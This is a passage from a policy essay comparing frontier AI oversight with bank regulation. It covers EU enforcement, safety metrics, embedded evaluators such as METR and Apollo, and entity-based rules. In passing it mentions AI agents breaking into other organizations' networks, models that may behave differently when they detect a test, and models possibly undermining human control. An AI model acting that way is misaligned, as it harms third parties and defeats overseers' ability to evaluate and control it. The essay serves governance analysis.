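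The AI Office has strong formal powers. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after these powers began. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

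By then, American agents had already broken into other organizations. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on September 11 a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as the first test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

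That is more than any American agency could do under a law written for AI. The FTC could demand similar documents, but it would then have to show consumer harm or deception. The AI Office can ask directly whether a company tested its model properly and kept it secure. Both companies have also signed a voluntary European code under which developers are expected to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The office has announced no fine or restriction against either company, so it is unclear whether it is willing to use its stronger powers.

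It may also lack authority over the incidents themselves. Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to them, probably because the Act regulates models that companies put on the European market. Mehta points out that the Act imposes some duties during a model's development but largely excludes tools a developer never intends to sell. If OpenAI's agents ran on a model already on sale in Europe, the AI Office has a good argument that the duty to manage the model's risks also covers testing. If OpenAI kept the model for itself, Europe's single statute may have the same gap as the American sector agencies.

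## Where the comparison with finance fails

The record of 2008 suggested that risks outside every regulator's mandate grow, agencies leave powers unused until the harm is obvious, voluntary schemes fail under stress, and warnings don't reach anyone who can act on them. A frontier developer differs from a bank in several ways, some of which make these predictions more likely to hold for AI and others less likely.

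### Charters and deposit insurance

A bank accepts supervision in return for a charter, deposit insurance and emergency loans from the government, so a supervisor can threaten to take away something the bank can't do without. An AI developer needs no licence to train a model and gets no such support. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, similarly argues that the FDA is powerful because it controls which medicines can be sold, while the nearest equivalents in AI are "haphazard". For example, only cloud services that hold federal data need certification.

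This difference strengthens the prediction about voluntary schemes. The SEC's programme failed even though the SEC could threaten to withdraw the investment banks' favourable capital treatment. AI developers have less to lose by breaking a promise. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments. ARI campaigns for binding rules, so others might judge some of those changes more kindly. Still, no outside body had the power to object to them.

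Deposit insurance also makes banks riskier, because insured depositors have little reason to ask what their bank does with the money. An AI developer's investors can lose their whole investment, so they should watch more closely. This difference slightly weakens the prediction that unregulated risks grow. But investors watch for their own losses, and much of the harm falls on others when a developer's AI agents break into someone else's network.

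Developers may already need informal government approval to release frontier models. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* states that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, officials are using their powers early, unlike in 2008, but developers get few of the protections of a licensing system, such as the criteria that a bank charter applicant can read beforehand.

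### Measuring safety

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, funded by $94 billion in deposits and $6 billion of its shareholders' money. Its capital is 6 percent of its assets, above the 5 percent minimum for a "well capitalized" bank on this measure under American rules. If borrowers default on $3 billion of loans, its capital falls to $3 billion against $97 billion of assets, or 3.1 percent. Below 4 percent, federal law restricts the bank's growth and requires it to submit a plan to rebuild its capital. At 2 percent, regulators normally have 90 days to take it over. Congress wrote these triggers in 1991, after regulators let failing savings banks stay open for years.

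The capital ratio can be misleading. Silicon Valley Bank looked well capitalized until shortly before it failed because the rules let it exclude most of its unrealized bond losses from the calculation. But supervisors could at least identify what the ratio left out.

AI has no equivalent number. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

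Even people with the same documents disagree about how to interpret them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's report and other internal data. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

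METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the underlying benchmark gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. If a law required extra safeguards once progress reached 1.5 times its old rate, Anthropic's lawyers and the regulator could disagree about whether the requirement applied, and each could support their position with a reasonable calculation.

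The lack of agreed measures strengthens the prediction that agencies will wait, because a cautious official can always ask for better evidence. It also makes premature restrictions easier. Commerce could restrict Fable 5 without showing that the model had crossed a threshold, because no threshold had been published.

### A handful of companies

The FDIC insures more than 4,000 banks, while *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten American companies at the AI frontier. This small number weakens the prediction that warnings will get lost, because one office could keep a team inside every frontier developer and know whom to call at each. No bank regulator can do that for its whole industry.

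Having few developers to oversee also has a drawback. Researchers could show that state bank examiners were too lenient because they had thousands of examinations to compare. With only eight developers, a lenient inspector could go undetected for years.

They also make it harder to copy a popular idea from finance, the self-regulatory organization. This is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and then to federal court. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, says that the executive branch is actively considering one for AI. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokers under the SEC's supervision. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites FINRA as a framework that moves at the industry's pace and uses its expertise.

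FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, so no single broker can easily dominate it. An equivalent body for frontier AI would have only a few leading developers as members, and each would be judging its direct competitors. According to Lawfare, careful design of the body's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency can prevent capture. But because the body would have so few members, the agency would have to do much more to prevent capture than the SEC does.

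### Closing a bank and withdrawing a model

When a bank fails, the FDIC usually closes it on a Friday and reopens it under a new owner on Monday. Insured customers keep their money, and the other losses, however large, are financial and can eventually be settled.

A model that runs only on its developer's servers is in some ways easier to shut down than a bank. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the day the order arrived, and the government did not need to find a buyer or pay depositors. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, nobody can recall every copy. The FDIC doesn't face this problem, because a failed bank has no copies that can go on lending.

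Delay does more harm when a company publishes a model's weights, though regulators are no more likely to delay. A regulator that acts late against a hosted model can still prevent further harm, but with published weights its last real chance comes before release. That is a good reason to demand more evidence for open releases, though published weights also let independent researchers look for dangers the developer missed.

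### The government as a customer

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The NSA decides which models count as "covered" under the June executive order, and it has an obvious use for a model that is very good at breaking into computers. Although the government also depends on banks, the OCC has no similar use for the bad loans its examiners find.

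A government that relies on a model may hesitate to suspend it, which strengthens the prediction about unused powers. This reliance also strengthens the prediction about information, at least for everyone outside the security agencies. Those agencies may learn of a dangerous ability before other officials do, and they may classify what they learn, in which case a state attorney general would not hear of it. But because the government is a big customer, it can write safety conditions into its contracts without waiting for Congress.

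### Six months of rule-writing

The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its main rules, which is fast for a federal agency, but AI may change a good deal in that time. The best-known measure of this change is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. If a model finishes nearly all the one-hour tasks, half of the ten-hour tasks and few of the fifty-hour ones, its horizon is ten hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, which the model itself may finish in minutes.

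Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Since 180 days is about 5.9 months, the growth over that period is:

2^(5.9 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.1

Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, or a little over three working days. At a growth rate of about tenfold a year, the horizon would reach about 84 hours, or roughly two working weeks, by the time the rules were ready. Developers would have a full year before they had to publish their frameworks. By comparison, Silicon Valley Bank's examiners fell behind when the bank tripled in size over two years.

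The growth rate of time horizons is less uncertain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. With a change of that size, horizons would still grow to between about 2.8 and 3.5 times their length over 180 days. But a consistent error in the human times could shift every horizon by more than a factor of two in either direction.

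AI models may also be improving more slowly at real work than the tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, estimates based on the trend were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as that inside Google. METR's own results show a similar weakness in tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

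These are good reasons not to treat 84 hours as a forecast of what AI will do in an office. They apply less to cyberattacks, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't, and models improve fastest on tasks with a checkable result. A rule that listed specific tests of hacking ability could easily be out of date by the time it took effect.

So speed makes two predictions more likely to come true. Risks outside the rules can grow in months rather than years, and an agency that waits for clear harm will be responding to a much weaker model than the one in use by then. Speed is also an argument against detailed rules. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles, having regulators and outside experts closely oversee how developers follow them, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume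 that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them. Bank law already combines rules and principles. Capital ratios are detailed rules, while the ban on "unsafe or unsound" practices is a principle that examiners apply case by case.

### Bank examiners and embedded evaluators

Somebody inside the company has to apply the principles, and on-site examination is probably the part of bank regulation that carries over best. The OCC and the Federal Reserve keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. When Dario Amodei proposed in September that developers admit "embedded evaluators", he cited these examiners as a precedent. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The table compares the two arrangements.

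| | Resident examiners at a large bank | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A federal agency | METR, a nonprofit |
| What they may see | By law, the bank's records and staff | Internal tools and systems, on terms Anthropic agrees to |
| Whom they report to | Their agency, in confidence | METR, which publishes its findings after any redactions |
| What they can order | Little themselves, but their agency can issue binding orders | Nothing |
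| Who can end the arrangement | Congress | Anthropic |

Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms are better than METR had before. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it changed none of their conclusions.

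METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far the newer approach goes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, but METR was free to disclose that it had done so.

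Bank examiners can give their agency everything they find, but the public rarely sees it. Embedded evaluators have the opposite weakness. METR tells the public its conclusions, but no official has a right to the evidence behind them. If METR found something alarming, it could publish a warning and hope that Anthropic or the government responded. Embedded evaluation therefore improves the flow of information but doesn't connect evaluators to anyone with the authority to give orders.

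Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison with banks, which have supervisors only because the government requires them. He expects that evaluators paid a fraction of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He prefers the comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

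The worry about jobs is weaker than it sounds, because bank examiners also earn less than bankers and often go to work for banks. The study of alternating state and federal examiners found no sign that this made them lenient. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the warning threshold. The objection about revocable authority is much harder to answer. An evaluator that knows the company can end the arrangement may avoid some disputes, and outsiders would never learn which ones.

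OpenAI's version shows how much a voluntary scheme depends on the host company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16 with four outside organizations. One, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

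Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12. The pilot may yet lead to fuller access, but for now it is a small piece of evidence that companies deliver less than they voluntarily promise.

Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. Amodei's November plan would write embedded evaluators into law, which would address the problem that their access can be revoked. For the evaluators to resemble bank examiners, the law would also have to give a government office their unredacted findings and the power to act on them.

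### Regulating the developer instead of the model

A bank examiner looks at the whole company, whereas most frontier AI laws begin with a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that frontier AI rules in different places largely agree on methods, such as risk assessment and public safety plans, but differ on what to govern. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover large developers as companies. It would apply to a company because of, say, its total yearly spending on AI research, regardless of the size of any one model.

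There are three main arguments against regulating individual AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. First, the training threshold is a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at coding than many frontier models and almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Second, the threshold will become harder to apply. If a covered model invents a more efficient way to train AI, and the company uses it to build a powerful model below the threshold, lawyers could argue at length over whether the new model is covered. Third, some dangers don't belong to a particular model. A company might let its secret training methods leak, or fail to notice an insider sabotaging its safety systems.

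Ball and Ramakrishnan cite finance and insurance as precedents because products in those industries also change quickly. AIG is an awkward example for them because its regulator had authority over the whole company and still did little about the swaps. Regulating the company would make it harder for a risk to fall outside the regulator's mandate, but the regulator would still have to examine the part of the company where the risk arises.

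A spending test would also miss some dangerous developers. A small company might build a capable model cheaply by training it on a rival's answers, or download published weights and remove the safeguards. The test could also cover companies it wasn't meant for. A carmaker may spend billions on self-driving software, and AI Now asks whether a retailer like Walmart becomes an AI company by building systems for its own use. Congress could exclude spending on narrow systems, but then officials would have to decide which research counts as narrow.

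These problems are real, but easier to solve than those of the training threshold. Auditors already know how to check what a company spends, and a developer that cut its research budget to escape the law would probably fall behind its competitors. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep rules for models and uses but rely on them less. The FRONTIER Act already uses spending to determine how many duties a developer has. To follow their advice, Congress would also have to use spending to determine whether the Act covers a developer at all.

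### Medical devices and aircraft

Some people would rather model AI oversight on industries where the government tests a product before anyone can buy it. That comparison is better than banking for flaws in a finished model, such as a tendency to help users design pathogens. Such a system puts the burden of proof on the company and lets the regulator withhold approval. It would also suit open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

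The FDA comparison works less well for testing itself. The FDA can decide what evidence would show that a heart valve works because the valve has one purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose and may behave differently when it detects a test. Requiring approval also does not guarantee that a regulator is independent. AI Now warns that the FDA's dependence on industry fees gives companies leverage over it.

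A test just before release also comes too late for some of the worst risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is one of the organizations that would embed evaluators, but the timing of the attack supports it.

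Medicine and aviation also regulate testing, which comes closer to the problem. A drug company generally can't begin testing a new drug on people until it has sent the FDA its plan and given the agency 30 days to object. An aircraft maker needs an experimental certificate before it flies a prototype. These permissions mean that the company has taken reasonable precautions for the trial, not that the product is safe to sell.

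Congress could require something similar before a developer gives an unreleased model broad access to its own computers. The developer would describe what the model could reach, who would monitor it and how staff would shut it down, and a regulator would have a few weeks to object. This would cover internal use, which a requirement for approval before sale would miss. But inspectors would still have to check that the company followed its plan once the model had access, and bank regulators have the most experience of keeping inspectors inside companies to do this.
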